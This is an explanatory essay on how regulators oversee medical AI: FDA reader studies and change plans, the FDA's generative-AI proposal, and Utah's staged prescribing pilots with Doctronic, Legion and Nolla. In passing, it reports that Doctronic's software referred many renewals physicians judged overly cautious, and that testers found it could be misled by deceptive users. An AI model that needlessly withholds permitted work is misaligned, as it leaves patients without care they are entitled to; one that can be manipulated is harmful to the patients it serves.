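Most diagnostic software advises a doctor who makes the decision. For such products, the FDA often wants a reader study, in which many clinicians read many cases with and without the software. Usually they read each case twice, several weeks apart so that they forget it, and half of them start with the software. Investigators then compare the clinicians' accuracy in the two conditions.

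Testing the software alone can't show whether it will help radiologists find more cancers. Suppose 100 mammograms show cancer and radiologists working alone find 80 of them. Two programs also find 80 each, so they have the same sensitivity. The first finds the same 80 as the radiologists, so it can't help them find more. The second finds 65 of those 80 and 15 of the 20 that the radiologists miss. If the radiologists accept ten of those 15 and keep all their own correct findings, they will find 90 cancers.

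Investigators need many readers as well as many cases, because some people benefit from software more than others. Suppose the software raises accuracy by 3 points on average, and readers' individual gains have a standard deviation of 4 points. The choice of cases adds a standard error of 1 point. With five readers, the total standard error is

√(4² ÷ 5 + 1²) ≈ 2.0 points

and the 95% interval runs from about −1 to +7 points. With 20 readers, it runs from about 0.4 to 5.6, so the study can show a benefit.

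Reader studies also differ from ordinary work. Investigators may include cancer in half of the cases to avoid needing thousands of healthy ones, whereas a radiologist who screens the public sees cancer in fewer than 1% of mammograms. Readers who expect that much cancer may look harder and pay more attention to the software's marks. A good result also doesn't justify removing the readers. A company whose software reports normal mammograms alone, as Vara's does, has to show how often the software is wrong on the cases that no radiologist will see.

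### Updates, monitoring and recalls

If a company changes a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, it normally has to apply to the FDA again. The eye system's manufacturer, for example, ran a new study when it paired an improved version with a cheaper handheld camera. According to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, the camera takes one photograph of each eye instead of two, and its photographs have less contrast and show less of the retina. The study enrolled patients at eight primary care sites between March and November 2023. The company funded it, and the FDA advised on the endpoints and statistics. The investigators call it preregistered, although the registration date they give is nearly four weeks after enrolment began.

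Requiring a new application for every update would discourage companies from improving their software. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA approves specified future updates when it authorises the device. The company describes each change it intends to make, how it will test the result, what score the new version must reach, and what the risks are. It can then release updates that follow the plan without a new application. In *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), Innolitics, a firm that helps companies get devices cleared, compares this to having the tests approved in advance.

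A plan for the eye system might allow the company to retrain it on more photographs from the same camera. The plan might also require the company to test each retrained version on new cases and show that neither sensitivity nor specificity is more than 2 percentage points below the original version's.

The first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). IntuitionLabs dates the FDA's final guidance on plans for AI software to August 2025. A plan can cover only changes the company foresees, which is a problem for a company that builds its product on someone else's language model.

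After a device goes on sale, its manufacturer must tell the FDA if it may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or if it malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one. Hospitals have reporting duties too, but doctors' offices don't. If a device turns out to be dangerous, the company can recall it, and the FDA can order a recall if the company refuses. A software recall may consist only of a corrected version or a warning to users.

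This arrangement depends on somebody noticing the harm. If the eye system misses a patient's retinopathy, the patient may not lose sight for years, and by then nobody may connect the loss with the screening. Software can also become less accurate when the patients or cameras change, even if the software stays the same. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the FDA's quality rules require manufacturers to verify a released device again when they change its design, which doesn't help with this kind of decline. In September 2025, the agency asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in use, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real World Performance of AI Enabled Medical Devices* (2025).

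### Decision support that needs no authorisation

Some medical software never goes through FDA review. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded certain software from the definition of a device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation, revised in January. The software must meet all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals from medical instruments.
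- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It advises a health professional, not a patient.
- It allows that professional to review the basis for its advice independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The last condition is close to a legal test for deference, because software can avoid review only if the doctor is supposed to check its output rather than just believe it. The eye system fails this condition because the clinic's staff can't interpret retinal images, and it fails the first because it analyses images. The clinic's language model might meet all four conditions if it showed nurses the passage in the guideline that supports each dose.

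But the condition concerns only what the software is designed to allow, so a product can meet it even if a busy nurse accepts the dose without reading the passage. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's advice unchecked automation bias, and it gives Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the new guidance, its title. No regulator has tested a product outside the FDA's remit, so a clinic that relies on one should check whether its nurses review the advice before accepting it.

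Under the January revision, the FDA will also ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a professional, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). A day after publishing the revision, the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports.

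### Language models whose uses nobody can list

The eye system takes one kind of input and decides whether to refer the patient, so a trial can test it on a thorough sample of cases. The clinic's language model answers whatever a nurse types. Suppose testers sort the possible questions into 500 kinds and want to show that serious errors are rarer than 1 in 1,000 for each kind. By the rule of 3, they would need 3,000 answers of each kind without a serious error, or 1.5 million in total, and nurses would still ask questions that fit none of the 500 kinds.

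Traditional evaluation tests a representative sample of inputs and outputs. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA said that for generative AI the range may be "too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The agency is considering an approach "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed".

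The paper first sorts functions by risk on two scales, which measure how independently the software acts, from giving general information to acting with no supervision, and how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. Among the FDA examples that Innolitics lists, advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high even though the software only gives information. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't lower the rank. Software for patients may rank higher than software for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a mistake.

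The company would then test the product in two stages. The first is benchmarking, which resembles a board exam and covers up to ten kinds of competence, depending on the product. These include recognising emergencies, staying within the product's scope, admitting uncertainty and calculating doses. Needless alarm counts as a failure too, so a model can't pass by sending everyone to hospital. The second stage is clinical confirmation, for which the paper lists five methods of increasing rigour:

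1. Run the product on records of past patients.
2. Run it alongside real care, with its outputs hidden from the staff.
3. Have actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its work on real cases.
5. Run a prospective study, in some cases a randomised trial.

This resembles the way boards license doctors, but the FDA would authorise each product only for a named use, even though the benchmarks would sample a wide range of skills. It would evaluate the finished product, "not the foundation model standing alone". (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that companies build products on.) Two companies that built different products on the same model would therefore need separate evaluations.

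The proposal leaves the standard of success open. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes two possible comparators, a panel of clinicians and "a median clinician in practice", which can set very different standards. The paper also suggests testing the clinician and the product together if they will be used together. Lenz objects that the FDA doesn't explain how a company should derive its acceptance criteria, and argues that this should be settled before choosing tests. The objection seems right, since a board exam is of little use to a regulator without a defensible passing score.

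The most consequential suggestion may be to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes the agency as considering "whether it is appropriate" to do this. Innolitics strongly favours the idea, arguing that a trial tests one version of a product at one moment and that its cost can bankrupt a small company. The firm's clients would benefit from the change, but the argument has some merit. Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance allowed a similar trade-off but that the agency has been reluctant to make it. Monitoring can replace earlier evidence only for errors that somebody will detect. If a product sends patients home, the FDA would have to require regular audits of those patients, and the evidence would include the first patients harmed.

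Companies that build on another developer's model face a further difficulty, because the developer can change the model without asking them. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily send the agency confidential information about their models, which device companies could then cite. Submitting this information would not authorise the model for any use, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). The information would help reviewers most if developers also promised to announce updates, but a developer whose main business is outside medicine has little reason to make that promise.

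### The FDA's position in late 2026

None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page for the paper, describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Covington, a law firm, expects that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and key guidance came years after a 2021 action plan.

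It is unclear whether the FDA has authorised a generative AI device. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that in June the company UpDoc announced clearance for what it describes as the first medical software with a patient-facing language model. But in September a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices, none of them generative.

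The conflict may be over what counts as a generative device. According to IntuitionLabs's account of the FDA's summary, UpDoc's conversational agent records blood glucose, meals and symptoms, and a separate service carries out insulin instructions that a doctor has written. If the language model doesn't choose the dose, the department may not regard the device as generative. Other companies could copy this design, which keeps the model's intended use narrow by not letting it choose the dose.

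Many companies avoid FDA review by selling administrative tools and other products that don't need authorisation. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, says most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". The FDA has included generative products in a pilot called TEMPO, which exempts companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.

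The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The American Medical Association responded in October by calling for risk-based oversight, which it says should protect patients and support responsible innovation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) also supports the two risk scales, with refinements, and warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access or discourage investment. Both groups accept that higher risk should require stricter evidence. The harder dispute is over who has to supply that evidence.

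Groups representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to hold developers responsible for how well their products work, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That is reasonable for a product's general accuracy, which a small clinic couldn't afford to test. But the Epic sepsis model needed very different alert thresholds at different hospitals, and a developer can't find the right threshold without local data. Hospitals will have to do some of the evaluation themselves or let the developer do it with their patients' records.

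In the United States, the FDA regulates products and the states license doctors. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. If courts or legislators agreed with them, states might have to license such systems.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union also regulates by intended use, but independent organisations called notified bodies assess most devices, rather than a central agency. A device that passes can carry the CE mark and be sold throughout the EU. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment almost always needs such an assessment. Outsiders often learn less about the evidence than in the United States, because manufacturers have to publish a summary of clinical performance only for implants and the highest-risk devices.

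The EU's AI Act adds requirements on training data, record-keeping and human oversight, though the EU has been reconsidering when and how these should apply to medical devices. Like the American change control plans, the act allows a developer to specify a change at the original assessment and make it later without a new assessment.

Great Britain accepts many devices with a CE mark, so a company may not need a separate assessment there. Britain's own rules derive from older European law, under which the makers of some low-risk software can certify their own products. Since 2024 the British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, has run a programme called the AI Airlock, in which companies and regulators test AI products together to find out what evidence they need. In June 2025 Britain tightened its rules on how manufacturers monitor devices after sale.

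## Granting authority in stages

Even after a system passes every test, a clinic has to decide how much to let it do on the first day. One solution is staged authority, in which the overseer gives the system more independence as reviewed cases accumulate and takes that independence back if performance falls. Supervisors treat medical residents this way, and Utah is now trying it with software that renews prescriptions.

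### The four stages

Suppose the clinic wants its language model to renew prescriptions for diabetes drugs. It could proceed like this:

| Stage | What the model does | What doctors do | If the model makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Makes a recommendation | Decide every case themselves | It reaches the patient only if the doctor adopts it |
| Prior review | Drafts each renewal | Approve each one before the pharmacy receives it | It reaches the patient if the doctor misses it |
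| Later review | Sends renewals to the pharmacy | Check every one afterwards | The patient may take the drug before anyone notices |
| Sampled review | Sends renewals to the pharmacy | Check a random share | Most mistakes go unseen unless the patient comes to harm |

In the first stage, doctors should record their decision before they see the model's recommendation. Otherwise a high rate of agreement may only show that they went along with the model.

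Before the first case, the clinic should write down how many cases the model must handle to advance, which errors count as serious, and how many errors it may make. By the 3/n rule, a model that handles 250 cases without a serious error could still have a serious error rate of up to about 1.2%. After 1,000 such cases, the limit falls to about 0.3%. Over 10,000 unsupervised renewals, those rates would mean about 120 and 30 serious errors.

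These bounds are valid only if reviewers notice every serious error. If tired doctors notice only half of them, the upper bound on the error rate after finding none in 250 cases is 2.4%. The clinic can measure the share that doctors notice by planting errors, as long as it stops any missed ones from reaching a pharmacy.

The clinic also needs a rule for suspending the model. Suppose doctors review 200 renewals a month and normally disagree with 2% of them. If the clinic suspends the model in any month when they disagree with ten or more, it will do so by chance about once every eleven years while the disagreement rate stays at 2%. If the rate rises to 6%, the clinic has about a three in four chance of suspending the model in the first month. A single serious injury should also be enough to bring back prior review.

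Sampled review gives much weaker protection. If doctors check a random 5% of renewals, about 20 serious errors will happen for each one they see, however many renewals the model handles. It makes sense to vary the rate by drug, perhaps checking every renewal of a blood thinner and very few of vitamin D.

When the developer releases a new version, the clinic can run it on the stored cases and ask doctors to look only at those where its decision has changed. This takes days rather than months. But the new version may ask patients questions whose answers aren't in the old records, so it should also go back to prior review for a while. The clinic could exempt small changes that the developer described in advance, as the FDA does with change control plans.

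### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* allows Doctronic's software to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The software can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title.

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label or pill bottle. The software then looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. It asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, symptoms and recent tests, and applies clinical guidelines. If the case falls outside the guidelines or raises a safety concern, the software passes it to a physician. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

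Physicians review the software's decisions in three phases:

| Phase | Cases | Review by a licensed physician |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The three phases therefore have to provide much of the scrutiny that would normally come from a regulator's review.

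Under Utah's amended agreement, each group of drugs advances separately after 250 prescriptions within that group, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy must approve the move from phase one to phase two, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The text signed before the amendment gives 250 patients in total, while JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* gives 250 renewals per drug class.

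The change is a clear improvement because, under the old rule, a good record with blood pressure tablets could have let the software renew blood thinners without prior review. The formulary, the list of drugs that the software may renew, has at least nine classes. If each class is its own group, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 renewals in advance for all the classes to reach phase two.

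A class can still be too broad. One class contains both aspirin and apixaban, a much stronger blood thinner, so 250 renewals in that class might include few for the more dangerous drug. The new rule also counts prescriptions, whereas the signed text counted patients. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle reports that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. Those renewals aren't independent, so they add less evidence than renewals for new patients.

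The 1.2% bound also covers easy and dangerous requests together. If one request in 20 is unsafe to renew, 250 requests will include about 12 unsafe ones. Even if the software stopped all 12, its true rate of approving unsafe requests could still be as high as 22%. Doctronic could test this directly by writing several hundred unsafe requests and checking how many the software approves.

### Pass marks

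The agreement names measures for each phase but sets no pass mark for any of them. In phase one, Doctronic reports how often the software approves eligible requests, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed. The agreement also has no rule for retesting new versions of the software, although Doctronic promises in its proposal to update it regularly and train it on clinical outcomes.

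Without a pass mark, the office has to decide what is good enough after seeing the results. Investigators avoid this mistake by fixing a non-inferiority margin in advance. Utah did set pass marks for Legion Health, whose software renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with the software on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

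The first of these marks allows at most four disagreements. Software with a true agreement rate of 99% would pass about 89% of the time, and software with a rate of 97% about 13%. This is a fairly good filter if careful physicians agree with each other at least that often.

### The first five months

Doctronic's early results suggest that physicians may not agree that often. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* both report figures that Utah published in May 2026. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

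A second physician reviewed the disputed renewals, and in 97% of all cases at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate. The second physician must therefore have accepted about two thirds of the disputed renewals. But this procedure can only raise the agreement rate, because the second physician saw none of the renewals that the first had approved. A fairer check would include a random sample of the approved renewals and hide the first physician's decisions.

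Legion's first pass mark would fail a system with 91% agreement. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that the office presented to the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with Doctronic's software as often as they agreed with each other. If so, a physician might fail Legion's test too. A better pass mark would count serious errors that a second physician confirms, since many disagreements are matters of judgment. The office analyzed Doctronic's disagreements and found that the risks were generally mild.

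The sample behind these figures was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has since started an independent review. Doctronic's reviewers judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If a patient doesn't mention that their kidneys are failing, and the prescription records don't show it, the software and the physician can agree and both be wrong. The American College of Physicians argues more broadly that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe for independent use. The office could look for shared errors by obtaining full health records for a random sample of patients, or by calling some of them a month later.

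Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might save physicians' time, since the software was overly cautious on nearly 9% of all requests. But the tuned software would be a new version, and its additional approvals would all come from cases that the old version classified as too risky to decide.

### Doctronic's study of 500 encounters

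Before the pilot, Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care video or telephone appointments, summarised in the proposal attached to the agreement. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2%. Experts reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed and judged the software better in 36.1% of them.

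These results reasonably support starting a supervised pilot, but they provide little evidence about renewals. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, whereas a renewal requires noticing that an old treatment has stopped being suitable. The study also measured only agreement with clinicians. In the expert review, the software was better than the clinician in 36.1% of cases. For the remaining 63.9%, the summary doesn't separate ties from cases where the software was worse.

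The software's diagnosis differed from the clinician's in about 95 cases, but their treatment plans differed in only four, so the plans were compatible in at least 91 of those 95 or so cases. Perhaps the treatment for many minor complaints is the same whatever the diagnosis, or perhaps the investigators counted very general plans as aligned. In either case, the 99.2% agreement on plans isn't strong evidence that the software can detect when a treatment is wrong.

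Doctronic also reports that the software made no "clinical hallucinations" in 500 cases, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. Both of the company's co-founders are among the investigators, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence than a larger study by the same team.

### The dispute with the medical board

In a letter dated 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the software was in use, and argued that every renewal requires a physician to reassess the patient. They warned that a patient who keeps renewing a drug without reassessment could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

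The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) promised to involve the board more in future and said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician still approved every renewal. These safeguards were a good reason not to stop phase one, but the board's argument applies mainly to phases two and three, when the drug can reach the patient before any physician reviews the case.

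In a memorandum two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) accepted part of the criticism. It acknowledged that a full health record contains information that prescription records lack, such as kidney tests, and that this information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot covers. But many patients have no regular doctor, so the office recommended encouraging access to the full record without requiring it.

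The memorandum's best argument is a comparison with what happens without the software. Utah already lets pharmacists dispense emergency refills of many drugs without a prescriber's approval, and busy clinics often approve renewals with little review. A patient who can't get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need. The memorandum concedes that the comparison is imperfect, since a pharmacist may know the patient and can speak to them in person.

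The office also proposed stricter rules for some drugs. For apixaban and two similar drugs, the software would have to ask about bleeding and recent procedures and refer the case to a physician if any answer was worrying. The patient would also need current laboratory results and a physician visit at about 90 days. These precautions are sensible but fit poorly with the memorandum's statement that the formulary already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Utah later removed two drugs from the formulary, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

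Accountability is less settled. A licensed physician's name appears on every renewal, and patients keep the right to sue. But under the signed agreement, the state's licensing division won't discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber, as long as they don't deal directly with the patient. The office also found that Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed removing the denial of liability and exempting renewals under the pilot from the cap. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, had criticised the contract as unclear about who is responsible for injuries.

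About three months after launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. That is reassuring about the software when it works with reviewers, but it doesn't show how the software would perform without them. The office also had no robust evidence yet that patients benefited. Outside testers had found potential weaknesses in how the software handled users who deliberately tried to mislead it. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one.

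### The acne agreement

In October 2026 Utah went further and authorised software that diagnoses a condition and chooses the first treatment. Nolla Health's app scans a patient's face, asks about their medical history, scores the severity of their acne and recommends one of eight topical treatments. It is not allowed to prescribe pills, and it must turn away or refer elsewhere anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

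News reports contradicted each other about the role of doctors. The headline of TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) describes prescribing "without direct human oversight", while the summary of KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) has doctors reviewing every case. The state's *Frequently Asked Questions* settles the matter, because the two reports describe different stages:

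| Stage | Review required |
|---|---|
| One | Two independent physicians approve every prescription before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | A physician reviews prescriptions weekly, after the software has sent them |
| Three | A physician reviews at least 10% each month, plus every reported injury or clinical disagreement |

Doctors therefore review every case at first, and the software can later prescribe before anyone has checked its decision. To reach stage two, it must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", such as pregnancy. TechSpot reports that the first stage covers 100 prescriptions and the second covers 400 patients, whereas the state describes a record across "hundreds of cases" before the software leaves the first stage.

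If 100 is the right number, the first 100 patients will provide little evidence about hard stops. Suppose ten of them should trigger one. Even if the software catches all ten, its true miss rate could be as high as 26%. Nolla can test simple rules about age or pregnancy in advance on thousands of invented patients, but it is harder to test whether real patients answer questions about these truthfully.

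The 95% mark is lower than Legion's, but the likely harm is smaller too. Nolla's chief executive says side effects are limited to local irritation or dryness, and most mistakes would leave a patient with the wrong cream for a few weeks. An overseer could reasonably accept more errors here than with a blood thinner.

### Renewing and withdrawing authority

Some of the acne pilot's rules improve on Doctronic's. Participants in such pilots must report a severe injury, critical failure or data breach within 24 hours. The report automatically pauses the software's independent operation and restores full physician review. Doctronic's agreement instead lets the office end the pilot at any time, for any reason, or ask the company for a plan to correct a problem. An automatic pause seems safer, because officials who have publicly defended a pilot may be slow to stop it.

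The acne agreement also prevents the company from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets a party change the safety rules only if all the parties sign the change. This gives some protection against what Mello calls "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny the tool first faced. But the protection depends on how the rules define a change. If they don't mention the software's version, the company could replace the model without breaking them.

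Utah's authorisations expire, which is probably their most useful feature for an overseer to copy. Each lasts at most 12 months before the office must decide whether to extend it. Doctronic's original term ended in October 2026. The signed agreement allows one extension of up to a year, while the state's *Frequently Asked Questions* allows up to two. The company has no property right in the arrangement, so the state can withdraw it more easily than it could revoke a doctor's licence.

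Withdrawing the software's authority is even easier if patients have another way to renew their prescriptions. Suppose the software renews blood pressure prescriptions for 5,000 people and the clinic suspends it. If a doctor needs ten minutes for each renewal, the clinic has more than 800 hours of extra work. It should limit the number of patients using the software to what its staff could take over, or arrange to extend existing prescriptions briefly during a suspension.

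### Proposals to license AI systems

Utah negotiates a separate agreement with each company. Several groups have proposed more general rules, but they disagree about what evidence an AI system should need and whether it should ever hold a licence.

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues for a licensing framework with common standards for when AI tools are ready to practise. As TechTarget reports, he points out that medicine standardised training to protect patients from "unproven practitioners". The strongest reason for such a framework is that Doctronic and Legion both renew prescriptions in the same state, but only one company's agreement has published pass marks. The main objection is that readiness to practise is too broad to test. Software can be ready to renew metformin but not apixaban, so common standards would have to be set for each task.

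Another proposal would require an AI system to score at least as high as the median human on licensing exams and then work under supervision. The exam is inexpensive to give and would keep weak systems away from patients. But medical exam scores are much weaker evidence of a machine's untested skills than of a person's, so nearly all the useful evidence must come from the supervised period. The proposal therefore also needs pass marks for that period, and a good exam score should not shorten it.

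The Cicero Institute, a policy group, has written a model act, a draft law that any state could adopt. Putting the rules in a statute lets legislators debate them openly and gives every company the same requirements. Utah's medical board, by contrast, learned of the Doctronic agreement after the launch. But legislators change statutes slowly, and evidence that was sufficient for one generation of software may not suit the next. A statute could instead require staged review and let a regulator set the numbers.

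Utah's slides for the medical board list a "digital residency" among several long-term possibilities. The FDA would evaluate the software's training, the state would monitor a supervised period, and the licensing division would discipline the software afterwards. For this to work, the FDA would have to agree to a role for which it has no settled policy, and the division would have to find a way to discipline software, presumably by penalising the company.

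In November 2026, a month after calling for risk-based oversight, the American Medical Association adopted a policy against licensing AI as a physician. The best argument for this policy is that a physician's licence covers an enormous range of work and assumes a person who can be held responsible for all of it. A regulator can demand stricter evidence for riskier products without granting anything so broad. The association represents doctors, who could lose work to licensed software, but that doesn't make its argument wrong. The more serious objection is that refusing a licence doesn't settle what evidence should let software act before a doctor has reviewed the case, because Utah can authorise Doctronic's third phase without calling the software a physician.
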